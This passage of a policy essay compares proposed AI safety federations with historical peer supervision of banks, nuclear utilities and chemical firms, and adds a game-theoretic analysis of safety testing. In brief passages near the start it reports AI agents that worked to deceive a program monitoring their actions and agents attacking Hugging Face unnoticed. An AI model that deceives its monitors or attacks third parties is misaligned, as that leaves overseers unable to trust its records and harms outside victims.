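
where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model and gives more weight to independent testers with deep access. On Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours with full access to the model's internals count five times as much as 1,000 hours through an ordinary public interface. The third scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. A developer with a powerful or erratic model would have to accept more testing, stricter isolation or slower deployment.

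The July incident exposes a weakness in the first measure. A model in a sealed test has almost no reach, so its score is very low. If *C* is 100, *A* is 0.9 and *R* is 0.02, the score is 1.8. Once the model can reach the internet, *R* might be 0.5 and the score 45. Mehta anticipates part of this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculating when their reach changes. But recalculating depends on somebody noticing the change, and OpenAI did not notice in time. A cautious supervisor would base the score on what a model could reach if its isolation failed.

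The third measure can be gamed in the way Cotra warns about. The agents in July believed a program would read the records of their actions, and hundreds of them worked on deceiving it.

Mehta also wants the requirements to tighten whenever capabilities across the industry advance unusually fast. A year before the panic of 1837, Indiana's board similarly told its branches to limit their lending. Developers would resist tighter requirements most during rapid advances, and an association they control might give in. Mehta's clearinghouse would belong to the government, but for now the proposal is for a voluntary pilot. The two US agencies Mehta suggests for it have no power to demand incident reports.

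Mehta's buffers also differ from bank capital, which covers losses. Extra testing and isolation make an accident less likely but pay for none of the damage. A federation that adopted them would still need a fund, or the kind of mutual liability that Friedman proposes. It should also accept warnings from victims, because a company like Hugging Face may notice an attack before the developer knows that its own agents are behind it.

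## Exit and expulsion

An early warning helps only if the member acts on it. If the member refuses, the federation's last resort is to expel it, but the member can threaten to leave first. How strong either threat is depends on what the member would lose outside the federation.

### What a cooperative lost by leaving

Members of the cooperative at Leer borrowed most heavily in February, June and August, while deposits peaked in May, October and November. The central institution took in the autumn surplus and paid it back when farmers needed it. Without it, the treasurer would have had to keep cash idle for months or turn borrowers away. According to Guinnane, most central institutions also gave each cooperative two lines of credit, one set by a formula and another for emergencies, which the institution could refuse.

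Some cooperatives needed this credit much more than others. In a sample of 58 credit cooperatives that belonged to the Cologne institution in 1897, about 40 percent owed it more than they had deposited. The rest would mainly have lost a safe place for spare money if they left, and a commercial bank would gladly have taken their deposits. Commercial banks were much less willing to make long loans to a village committee they knew nothing about, and they were unreliable in a crisis. When war with Denmark broke out in 1864, banks rushed to raise cash and broke their promises of credit to Schulze-Delitzsch's cooperatives.

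An expelled cooperative also lost the group's name and auditors, usually when it most needed both. Savers gave more weight to a clean report from a reputable association than to the same report from a private auditor. Schulze-Delitzsch's newspaper accused Raiffeisen's association of disowning troubled cooperatives to avoid scandal: "They deny an unlucky brother three times before the cock crows!" The accusation came from a rival, but associations did have a reason to expel failing members, because doing so protected the group's name while harming those members' depositors.

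Before 1914 the main groups did not formally guarantee their members' deposits, so a cooperative that left lost only the possibility of an emergency loan. A German cooperative bank that left today would lose the coverage of the protection scheme.

Large cooperatives had the least to fear from expulsion. About 35 percent of limited-liability cooperatives belonged to no central institution, and these had far more members on average than the ones that did belong. Many of them could probably borrow from commercial banks on their own.

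### Did rivalry between federations lower standards?

A cooperative that disliked its auditors could look for another group. In 1910 Raiffeisen's association in Bavaria blamed complaints about the cost of its audits on rival associations trying to lure its members away. Raiffeisen's group aimed for more audits than the law required, so a rival could easily have charged less. Haas's group only recommended several things that Raiffeisen's required, and by the First World War it had 11,165 credit cooperatives to Raiffeisen's 4,400.

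Haas's success may partly reflect a race towards the loosest rules, but it had other causes too. Cooperative leaders in Bavaria and Baden did not want to hand control to a Prussian organisation, and Raiffeisen's open piety put some people off. Haas's group also required audits before the law did.

Competition also gave the groups a reason to be strict, because a group could lose savers and member cooperatives after a scandal. In 1901 Schulze-Delitzsch's newspaper reported that Raiffeisen's branch in Posen was offering savers an unusually high 4.5 percent, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. In 1902 it carried three notices about dishonest treasurers in Raiffeisen cooperatives. Guinnane argues that these attacks forced each group to police its own members and greatly strengthened the auditing associations.

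He is probably right that rivalry raised standards overall, but his evidence comes from the cooperative press and the associations' records, and he does not compare failure rates in places with more and less rivalry. This effect depended on savers, who could lose money if a cooperative failed and could move it to a group they trusted more.

By contrast, if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital suffers, and most of the developer's customers may never notice. Two rival AI federations would therefore compete mainly to please developers. The one with lighter rules would probably attract more members unless large customers, insurers or governments insisted on the stricter one.

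### Arkéa's attempt to leave Crédit Mutuel

Crédit Mutuel is a French network of local cooperative banks. These belong to regional federations, which belong to a national confederation. The confederation can give orders to its members' managers and penalise those who disobey. Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a group based in Brittany, grew out of a 2002 merger of several regional federations' banking operations and had more than €128 billion in assets by 2018.

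Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2022) said it wanted to leave because the confederation threatened its strategic autonomy and "entrepreneurial freedom". The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported less flattering explanations, such as inflated egos on both sides and Arkéa's frustration with more traditional partners. It also noted that Nicolas Théry led both the confederation and CM11-CIC, another regional group. Arkéa therefore had to follow the orders of a body whose president also ran one of its rivals.

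In May 2016 Arkéa's chairman, Jean-Pierre Denis, proposed an "orderly separation", according to Confédération Nationale du Crédit Mutuel (2016). Arkéa would have had its own central body, freeing it from the confederation's control, while its local banks would have kept the Crédit Mutuel name, one of the main benefits of membership. The confederation flatly rejected having more than one central body.

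Supervisors made it more expensive for Arkéa to threaten to leave. In 2015 the European Central Bank decided to supervise Arkéa through the confederation and required it to hold extra capital, partly because it might leave. Arkéa sued and lost. The General Court of the European Union's summary, *The ECB may exercise prudential supervision of the Groupe Crédit mutuel* (2017), explains that Arkéa would lose the other members' financial support if it left, which could lower its credit rating and raise its borrowing costs. The judges therefore allowed the ECB to require the extra capital before any exit.

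Arkéa asked the boards of its local banks to vote on independence in the spring of 2018, although the confederation had threatened to discipline any bank that did so. Crédit Mutuel Arkéa's *Les caisses locales choisissent l’indépendance pour Arkéa à 94.5 %* (2018) announced that 94.5 percent of the 307 banks taking part had chosen independence. Support was 97.7 percent in Brittany and 85 percent in the south-west. But the voters were 2,876 directors, and the banks' ordinary members had no vote.

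Two days later the confederation's board proposed new powers for itself. According to Crédit Mutuel Arkéa's *La Confédération Nationale du Crédit Mutuel tente un passage en force* (2018), these would have let the confederation remove Arkéa's chairman and other leaders without disciplinary proceedings.

The confederation also wrote the rules for leaving, and the current version is Confédération Nationale du Crédit Mutuel's *Décision de caractère général n° 1-2019 relative à la désaffiliation des affiliés* (2024). A local bank needs the confederation's permission to hold a vote, the support of two-thirds of the members present or represented, and then the confederation's approval to leave. It must pay an indemnity and offer to drop any lawsuits connected with its departure. On leaving, it loses the Crédit Mutuel name and mutual support, and it must stop banking and go into liquidation unless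 a supervisor grants it a new licence. Each local bank decides separately, so a regional group cannot take unwilling banks with it.

Arkéa was still discussing independence with supervisors in October 2020, according to Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2020). Meanwhile, the confederation was losing some control over the shared name. Casalonga's *EU General Court* (2019), a summary by Arkéa's lawyers, reports that in 2019 an EU court annulled the confederation's European trademark on "Crédit Mutuel" for services closely linked to banking. In January 2023 France's highest administrative court struck down a rule that forced regional groups to use the name. The same ruling upheld the confederation's powers to monitor risky products and large acquisitions, according to Confédération Nationale du Crédit Mutuel and Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2023).

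The two sides settled in May 2023. Under the agreement, regional groups may set their own strategy within financial safety rules, and federations can veto decisions that damage their vital interests, such as local jobs or computer systems (Crédit Mutuel, 2023). The head of the Brittany federation became a vice-chairman of the confederation and chairman of its risk committee. Arkéa's local banks were then to consider dropping the plan to leave. In February 2026, Arkéa still reported on networks called Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne and Crédit Mutuel du Sud-Ouest (Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, 2026).

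The high cost of leaving helped keep Arkéa inside, but its threat to leave won it a veto and a senior post. A single village bank with the same complaints would probably have got neither. There is little sign that the dispute hurt Arkéa's business, since its assets had grown to €189 billion by the settlement.

Arkéa's complaints were mostly about strategy and control, and the confederation kept its powers over risk, so it would be unfair to treat Arkéa as a reckless bank trying to avoid inspection. But a member that is too big to lose can bargain over who supervises it, and all three members of an AI federation of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be that big.

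### What AI developers could withhold

The German federations could threaten a cooperative's credit because the cooperatives jointly owned the bank that supplied it. AI developers depend on several shared or purchased resources, but they collectively own few of them.

| Resource | Who controls it | Would losing it hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | A little, since a large developer finds many threats itself |
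| Shared tests | Developers, outside evaluators and CAISI | A little, since a developer can write its own tests |
| Certification | SAFA, if it certifies developers as well as auditors | Only if customers, insurers or governments require it |
| Insurance | Insurers, or a future mutual | Not much for the richest developers, which can insure themselves |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Severely for a developer that rents most of its computing power, hardly at all for Google |
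| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, though Google and some others design their own | Severely for most developers once they need to expand |

Withholding threat information or tests would also be a poor punishment for a safety lapse. It would make the careless developer's models less safe, and attackers could use what they learned from those models against other developers' models. A federation should probably keep sharing urgent warnings even with a company it has expelled.

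Refusing to sell cloud computing or chips to a developer would seriously hurt it, but individual companies control these products and earn a great deal from selling them. Google would have to turn away a paying customer that is also a competitor, and others would suspect its motives. Another cloud provider might take the customer on. Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed a new AI regulator, seems unlikely to cut off customers at a federation's request. Antitrust law may also forbid companies to agree to refuse a customer.

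Developers could try to build their own version of a central institution by buying computing power together and making access depend on a good audit. Losing access would matter only if the shared pool met a large part of each member's needs. The largest developers have already made huge purchase commitments of their own, so they would have little reason to rely on a shared pool.

Certification may be the most promising of the six. A federation loses little by withdrawing it, and doing so doesn't make anyone's model more dangerous. But its value would depend on buyers insisting on it, and a federation can't create that demand by itself.

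### The value of the next round

Developers can also punish a firm that skips tests by skipping them too. The game in the opening section had only one round, but developers face the same choice with every new model. Suppose both firms test until one skips, and after that both skip forever. Each firm values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1.

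A firm that always tests gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A firm that skips gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Testing is at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So the firms can sustain testing without any federation if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If skipping tests could give a firm a decisive lead, raising the payoff from 5 to 20, the threshold rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19, or about 0.89.

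The value of *δ* depends on a firm's patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. Once somebody wins the race, past behaviour no longer affects anyone's payoff. If *h* is the chance of that happening before the next round, a patient firm that discounts the future by only 5 percent a round has *δ* = 0.95 × (1 − *h*). With the original payoffs, firms keep testing as long as *h* is below about 47 percent. With a prize of 20, that limit falls to about 6 percent.

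The belief that the race will soon be over therefore weakens peer discipline, because a lead seems more valuable and rivals seem to have less time to retaliate. This holds even if the belief is false, and a firm that only suspects its rival of holding it has a reason to skip safety standards first. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up will make the belief easier to hold.

Village banks had much less of this problem because none could take over German banking, and most expected to deal with the same central institution for decades.

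If rivals need two rounds to notice that a firm has skipped, the firm collects the high payoff twice, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 with the original payoffs and from 0.89 to about 0.95 with the larger prize. Quick inspections therefore help even when a federation cannot impose penalties.

The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the firms themselves and endanger the public. They would be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again. With the original payoffs, they could forgive to some extent and still deter cheating. But if a firm gains 17 by skipping and loses only 2 in each round of retaliation, even a perfectly patient firm would have to expect at least nine rounds to be deterred.

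A penalty aimed at the firm that cheated would avoid much of this damage. If expulsion lowers a firm's payoff by an extra *L* in every later round, the threshold with the larger prize becomes 17/(19 + *L*). Bringing it back down to 0.5 would require an *L* of 15, five times what a firm earns in a round by testing. Of the resources in the table, only computing power and chips could plausibly matter that much.

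### Outsiders

Retaliation and expulsion have no effect on a company that never joined. In the original game, if an outsider always skips testing, a member gains 1 per round by leaving and skipping testing too. The federation's services must therefore be worth at least 1 per round to keep that member inside. Anthropic gave similar reasoning when it dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026.

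李 reports a worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and shut open-model developers out of writing the standards. Companies with no say in the rules would have a good reason to stay out or set up a looser federation. Giving them votes might bring some of them in, perhaps including Meta, but companies that dislike strict rules could use those votes to weaken the rules.

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A federation could expel such a developer after a dangerous release, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore even more important for these models, since later penalties can only discourage future mistakes.

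Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign the White House accord, and several of them release open weights. An American industry body would have little to withhold from them. Restricting their supply of advanced chips might hurt them, but that power belongs mainly to governments.

Members can also slow down only as much as their lead over outsiders allows. A group that is six months ahead could spend three months on extra tests of a dangerous model and still be in front, but it would lose its lead if it waited two years. Members could delay longer if outsiders build new models by copying the members' released ones, because the delay would then slow the outsiders too.

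### A federation with very few members

With six developers, each has only five rivals to follow, so it can follow them closely. Developers can test one another's models on release day, and researchers who change jobs bring news with them. Each developer also has enough at stake to pay for inspections. However, rivals see far less of what happens before release, and even OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face in time.

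The small number of AI developers also makes the threat of expulsion hard to believe, because members would know from the start how much the federation would lose by carrying it out. Expelling one of the 4,400 credit cooperatives in Raiffeisen's group would have removed about 0.02 percent of them. A federation of six developers would lose a sixth of its members, and one made up of SAFA's three founders would lose a third. The expelled company could keep selling its models without federation inspections, and the remaining members would be under pressure to relax their own rules.

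For AI developers, the difficulty of making credible threats probably outweighs the advantage of being able to observe one another easily. Easy observation is very useful if most developers want to test and only need assurance that their rivals are testing too. It is much less useful against a member that expects to win the race by skipping tests, because the others may see what it is doing but have no threat it would believe.

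Smaller penalties would be easier to carry out than expulsion. A federation could suspend the certificate of one model or publish an auditor's findings without expelling the developer. It could also require new members to pay a deposit, which they would forfeit by leaving, much as a departing Crédit Mutuel bank owes an indemnity. A large deposit would discourage companies from joining, so the federation might have to start with a small one and raise it as membership became more valuable.

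## The state behind the federations

Forfeiting a deposit deters members from leaving only if someone can make them pay it, and in practice that is a court. Every federation described so far relied on the state for at least this kind of enforcement, and most relied on it for much more. Governments may therefore deserve part of the credit that peers get for disciplining one another.

### What the state gave German cooperatives

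At first the state mostly hindered the cooperatives. Several German governments harassed them in the 1850s and early 1860s, and in 1859 Saxony stopped Schulze-Delitzsch's group from meeting in Dresden. Cooperatives also had no clear standing in court, so a bank that lent to one was technically lending to some of its members. The movement grew anyway, and by 1861, before any law protected it, Schulze-Delitzsch's group had 364 credit cooperatives and nearly 49,000 members.

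Public support came later, in pieces.

| What the state supplied | When | What peers already had |
|---|---|---|
| Secure legal status | 1867 in Prussia, 1868 across northern Germany | Several hundred working cooperatives |
| Compulsory audits | 1889 | Audits that the main groups organised for their own members |
| Cheap credit through a Prussian state bank | 1895 | At least ten regional central institutions |
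| General state supervision of banks | From 1931 | About 50 years of audits by the associations |
| Compulsory membership of an auditing association | 1934 | More than 96 percent of credit cooperatives in an association by 1914 |
| Supervision of DZ BANK by the European Central Bank | 2014 | The BVR's own monitoring, on top of national supervision |
| Statutory deposit guarantee | 2015 | A protection scheme dating from 1934 |

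Peers had usually built their own version of what the state later supplied, except for legal status. A villager's promise to cover the cooperative's debts was worth little unless creditors could sue him, and no auditing association could give them that right.

State help could also have political motives. In 1866 Bismarck supported a state loan of 5,000 thalers to a failing Schulze-Delitzsch cooperative in Berlin. The cooperative could offer only poor security, but Bismarck saw that a public rescue would embarrass Schulze-Delitzsch, who preached self-help (Guinnane 2012, *State Support for the German Cooperative Movement, 1860–1914*).

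### Prussia's cooperative bank

The Preussenkasse, the Prussian state bank founded in 1895, is harder to judge than the laws. The government provided all its original capital and appointed its directors. Cooperative leaders sat on an advisory body with no power over management. The bank lent to regional central institutions at below-market rates, and they lent to local cooperatives.

Crüger, who led Schulze-Delitzsch's group, thought the regional institutions existed because of this subsidy. If he was right, the discipline that came from controlling a cooperative's credit ultimately came from the state. He could point to East and West Prussia, in the east of the country, where the number of local cooperatives grew by 9.7 percent a year from 1890 to 1895, then by 28 percent a year until 1897. Critics within the movement called some of the new cooperatives *Pumpkassen*, from a slang word for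 borrowing.

His argument is weaker elsewhere. The ten regional institutions in the table opened between 1884 and 1894, too early for the Preussenkasse to have created them. In 1913 the central institutions of Haas's group owed the Preussenkasse 30 million marks out of total liabilities of about 312 million, and ten of the 24 owed it nothing. In most years the Cologne institution lent the Preussenkasse more than it borrowed from it. Guinnane concludes that state aid enlarged the system but was "hardly crucial" to the central institutions already running.

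These figures may understate what the state bank was worth in an emergency. The Cologne institution was a net borrower from the state only once before the war, in the crisis year of 1909. Guinnane guesses that a private bank would have lent it the money at a higher rate. That may be right, but commercial banks had broken their promises to cooperatives in the panic of 1864. Savers may also have been calmer in ordinary years because they knew a state bank stood behind their own, an effect that can't be measured from a balance sheet.

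Public credit also affected discipline among the cooperatives. The Preussenkasse signed exclusive agreements with central institutions, and most of those demanded similar promises from their local members. A cooperative that had to do all its business with one bank could not keep a second in reserve, so exclusion would harm it more. Cooperative leaders resented the terms, which one speaker compared to thumbscrews at the Haas group's 1898 meeting, after a sudden rise in interest rates.

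Schulze-Delitzsch's followers had their own bank, founded in 1864 without state capital. It made severe losses for several years, and Dresdner Bank bought it in 1904. The state's bank, the Preussenkasse, lasted longer. Its descendant, DZ BANK, is now at the centre of the German cooperative network.

The best German evidence that peers can supervise each other alone comes from before 1931, when the associations inspected cooperatives with no public bank inspector above them. Few cooperatives failed in the decades before the First World War. Today BaFin and the Bundesbank supervise most of the local banks, and they can use the associations' audit reports. Public and peer supervision are now so closely connected that it's hard to say how the associations would do by themselves.

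### The Suffolk system

New England's banks also policed one another with little help from officials. A Boston shopkeeper could not easily tell what a banknote from rural Maine was worth. In 1819 the Suffolk Bank of Boston began redeeming country banks' notes on agreed terms. Participating banks kept deposits in Boston that earned no interest, and they paid extra if they overdrew.

Many country banks refused to join. In 1824 the Suffolk Bank asked the other Boston banks to help pay for collecting these banks' notes and presenting them for coin in large amounts without warning. A country bank that had issued $100,000 of notes and held $15,000 in coin, for example, could not pay if somebody brought in $20,000 of notes on one morning. Joining was the safest defence against such demands.

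Once a bank had joined, one of the Boston banks monitored it and owed the others for any loss they suffered in clearing its notes. The Boston bank therefore had both the authority to discipline the country bank and a reason to do so. A country bank that issued too many notes soon faced demands to redeem them. Indiana's board later combined authority and incentive in a similar way.

By the late 1820s, banknotes from all over New England traded at full value throughout the region. Calomiris and Kahn compared New England's banks with those in nearby states, using balance sheets and the discounts at which notes traded. New Englanders accepted notes with less coin behind them, and their banks did more business relative to the size of the economy. Banking services were spread less evenly than in the Middle Atlantic states, but New England's worst-served areas were mostly served as well as the worst-served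 areas there.

Like Indiana's branches, New England's banks stopped paying out coin in the panic of 1837, but state banking commissioners in Connecticut and Maine praised the system's discipline and stability during the panic. Their praise is weak evidence, though they had less reason to exaggerate than the Boston banks did.

The system's weakness was that it depended on the Suffolk Bank, which wanted to limit competition from country banks and profit from the deposits it forced others to keep. Calomiris and Kahn say that in some cases it was plainly selling "protection" against its own threats. Country banks eventually backed a competitor, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, which opened in 1858, and the Suffolk Bank soon gave up the business. Any AI developer or chip maker that tried to discipline the industry by controlling something the others needed would also be suspected, with some justification,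 of acting in its own interest.

The Suffolk Bank had no public authority, but it could rely on contract law. Every note was a promise to pay coin on demand, and a bank that broke the promise could be sued. Without that legal backing, banks would not have feared having their notes presented in bulk for payment.

### The clearing houses

New York's banks founded a clearing house in 1853 to settle cheques in one place. Its powers over members soon included setting rules on how much cash they had to hold and guidelines on what they could lend against. An expelled bank would have had to settle cheques on its own, and the public would have taken the expulsion as a sign of trouble. Calomiris and Kahn consider the threat of expulsion highly credible, because membership was valuable and the other members stood to lose money if they let a weak bank carry on.

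In a panic, the members lent to one another through the clearing house. A bank that was short of cash pledged some of its sound loans to the clearing house and received certificates, typically for about three-quarters of the loans' value. Other members accepted the certificates in place of cash, so a bank that pledged $1 million of loans could settle $750,000 of debts to them and keep its cash for depositors. If the bank failed and the pledged loans fell short, all the members shared the loss.

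Banks in the American South sometimes cooperated without even that much organisation. During the panic of 1837, their representatives met in Charleston and agreed to keep accepting one another's notes and to limit how fast any bank could grow in the meantime. The region had a few large banks with overlapping branches, which made it easier for them to monitor one another.

The clearing houses were most effective with their own members and fairly useless with non-members. Both were evident in New York in October 1907. When depositors began to doubt the Mercantile National Bank, a member, the clearing house examined its books and agreed to support it on condition that its president and directors resign, which they did within days. No German association or AI federation has had that kind of power.

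But the city's trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did, had mostly stopped using the clearing house a few years earlier, after it told them to hold larger cash reserves. One of them, the Knickerbocker Trust, asked for help, did not get it and closed on 22 October. The run spread to other trusts. J. P. Morgan organised private loans, the US Treasury deposited $25 million in the city's national banks, and the clearing house did not issue certificates until 26 October. Banks across the country then restricted cash withdrawals for weeks.

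The clearing house had kept its own membership sound by excluding weaker firms, but the danger remained among the firms it excluded. A federation of three careful AI developers could likewise have an excellent record among its members and still fail to prevent a disaster caused by a company outside it.

Government also had a role in the clearing houses. From the 1860s, many of the New York members were national banks, which federal examiners inspected and the law required to hold reserves. After the Panic of 1907, Congress decided that private arrangements were not enough, and in 1913 it created the Federal Reserve.

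Calomiris and Kahn would like banks to take over much of the regulation that governments now do, but they still rely on the state. Courts have to enforce the agreements and punish fraud, and antitrust officials have to keep several groups of banks in competition. They also accept that no private scheme has enough assets to pay when failures spread through a whole economy. Peers kept banks in order for long periods without a public supervisor doing the daily work, but they always needed courts, and the worst panics tended to exhaust whatever the banks had set aside.

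### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Bank failures hurt depositors, who could choose their bank. Accidents at reactors and chemical plants can hurt people nearby who have no contract with the owner, so in that respect those industries resemble AI more closely than banking does.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one utility's accident could turn the public against every other utility's reactors. INPO's president answers to a board made up mostly of utility chief executives.

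Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 spent five or six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks on site. Roughly a third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. No one could inspect their own employer's plant. The staff on loan knew how a control room worked, and they took what they learned at INPO back to their own plants.

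INPO grades plants from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but its president has disclosed them to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose business he is endangering. Utilities also have a financial reason to want good grades, because the mutual that insures them against damage to their own plants, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

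Thomas points out that no government body supervises INPO itself, although one supervises FINRA. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, regulates the plants directly, with its own inspectors and ratings. NRC rules require a reactor in the lowest of the agency's five rating categories to shut down.

In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner did not take INPO's criticism seriously until the government closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the trouble started with the company's top managers, and the chief executive left in 1988.

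The industry did become safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. For 2025 the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category and the other five in the next one down, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to INPO. Jeff Place of INPO gave most of the credit to the utilities in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Both bodies can miss problems, as in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid.

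INPO and the NRC still work together. INPO wrote the section on the industry in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it (Claims Journal, 2010). According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought the model suited nuclear power because utilities cannot operate without the government's permission, there were only 26 of them, and they compete much less than most companies. AI developers are even fewer, but they compete fiercely and need no licence to run a model.

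### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a looser arrangement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and in polls most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to take part in a programme called Responsible Care.

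Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress and sent in the result with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody for this in the programme's first decade.

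King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether self-regulation worked without penalties. It followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers data that the companies had not prepared for them. They gave each plant a yearly score,

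*E* = Σ *e* / *q*,

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical released and *q* is the size of spill at which the government demands a report. A pound of something with a threshold of one pound therefore counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of something with a threshold of 5,000. They then compared the plant's score with what one would expect from its size and its branch of the industry that year, and averaged the results for each company.

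Companies that were dirtier than their competitors were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of their industry. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were getting cleaner too, but the programme doesn't seem to have sped up their progress. King and Lenox suspect that membership allowed poor performers to look like everybody else.

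They interpreted this result cautiously. The evidence that membership did not help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Their models also explained very little of the variation in how fast companies improved.

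In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, accounting for companies' choice of whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Another statistical method lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents prevented, which would still be a worthwhile reduction.

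One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Exchanging advice may be enough to make companies better at protecting themselves. If AI developers are similar, a federation without penalties might be good at stopping model theft, which every developer wants to prevent, but bad at reducing risks that fall mainly on the public.

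Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in 2005, an obvious remedy for companies grading themselves. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had effects too small or too uneven to detect. But the certifiers mostly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company could meet that requirement while setting modest goals.

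Under the White House accord, each AI developer is to hire an outside auditor and write its own minimum standards. The chemical companies had auditors and common codes, and it is difficult to find any benefit from adding the auditors. That is a reason to worry that the accord will achieve little.

The industry's own assessment is more positive. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the cut.

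King and Lenox attributed the difference between INPO and Responsible Care partly to the NRC, which Rees had called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to turn to. Chemical companies are also more numerous than nuclear utilities and compete harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the regulator's effect. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued more generally that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

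### The cases side by side

| Case | State backing | Power to exclude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German federations, 1870s to 1914 | Courts, an audit law from 1889, some cheap credit from 1895 | Strong over small cooperatives that needed credit, weak over large ones | Rapid growth and few failures |
| German protection scheme today | Compulsory audits and membership, state supervisors, a deposit guarantee law | Expulsion, after milder steps | Depositors safe, some expensive rescues |
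| Suffolk system, 1819–58 | Courts and bank charters | Strong, through the Suffolk Bank | Notes at full value, much resentment, collapse once a competitor appeared |
| New York Clearing House, 1853–1913 | Courts, and federal supervision of many members from the 1860s | Strong over members, none over trusts | Good control of members, but outside help needed in 1907 |
| State Bank of Indiana, 1834–65 | A statute, and five of 18 board seats | Strong: the board could close a branch | No losses to creditors |
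| Private deposit insurers in Ohio, Maryland and Rhode Island, to 1991 | State charters and examiners, no promise of public money | Weak over the largest members | All three collapsed |
| Polish credit unions, to 2012 | Courts, no state bank supervisor | Weak in practice | 44 of 55 needed recovery plans |
| INPO, since 1979 | A federal regulator that can close plants | Strong, because members need the mutual's insurance | Large safety gains, shared with the regulator |
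| Responsible Care, since 1989 | Environmental law, but nobody to enforce the codes | On paper only in the first decade | No clear gain on pollution, mixed evidence on accidents |

In this table, the power to exclude is more closely associated with success than state backing is. But there are only nine cases, and nobody picked them at random. Historians write about systems that lasted or collapsed spectacularly, and economists studied Responsible Care because the law already required chemical plants to report their emissions. A federation that had mediocre results for ten years and then quietly disbanded would probably be missing from the table.

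State backing also depends partly on how well the peers perform. Poland's government took over supervision of credit unions because it distrusted their self-supervision, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in response to the Panic of 1907. Governments have less reason to step in where peers are coping, so light state backing can look more effective than it is.

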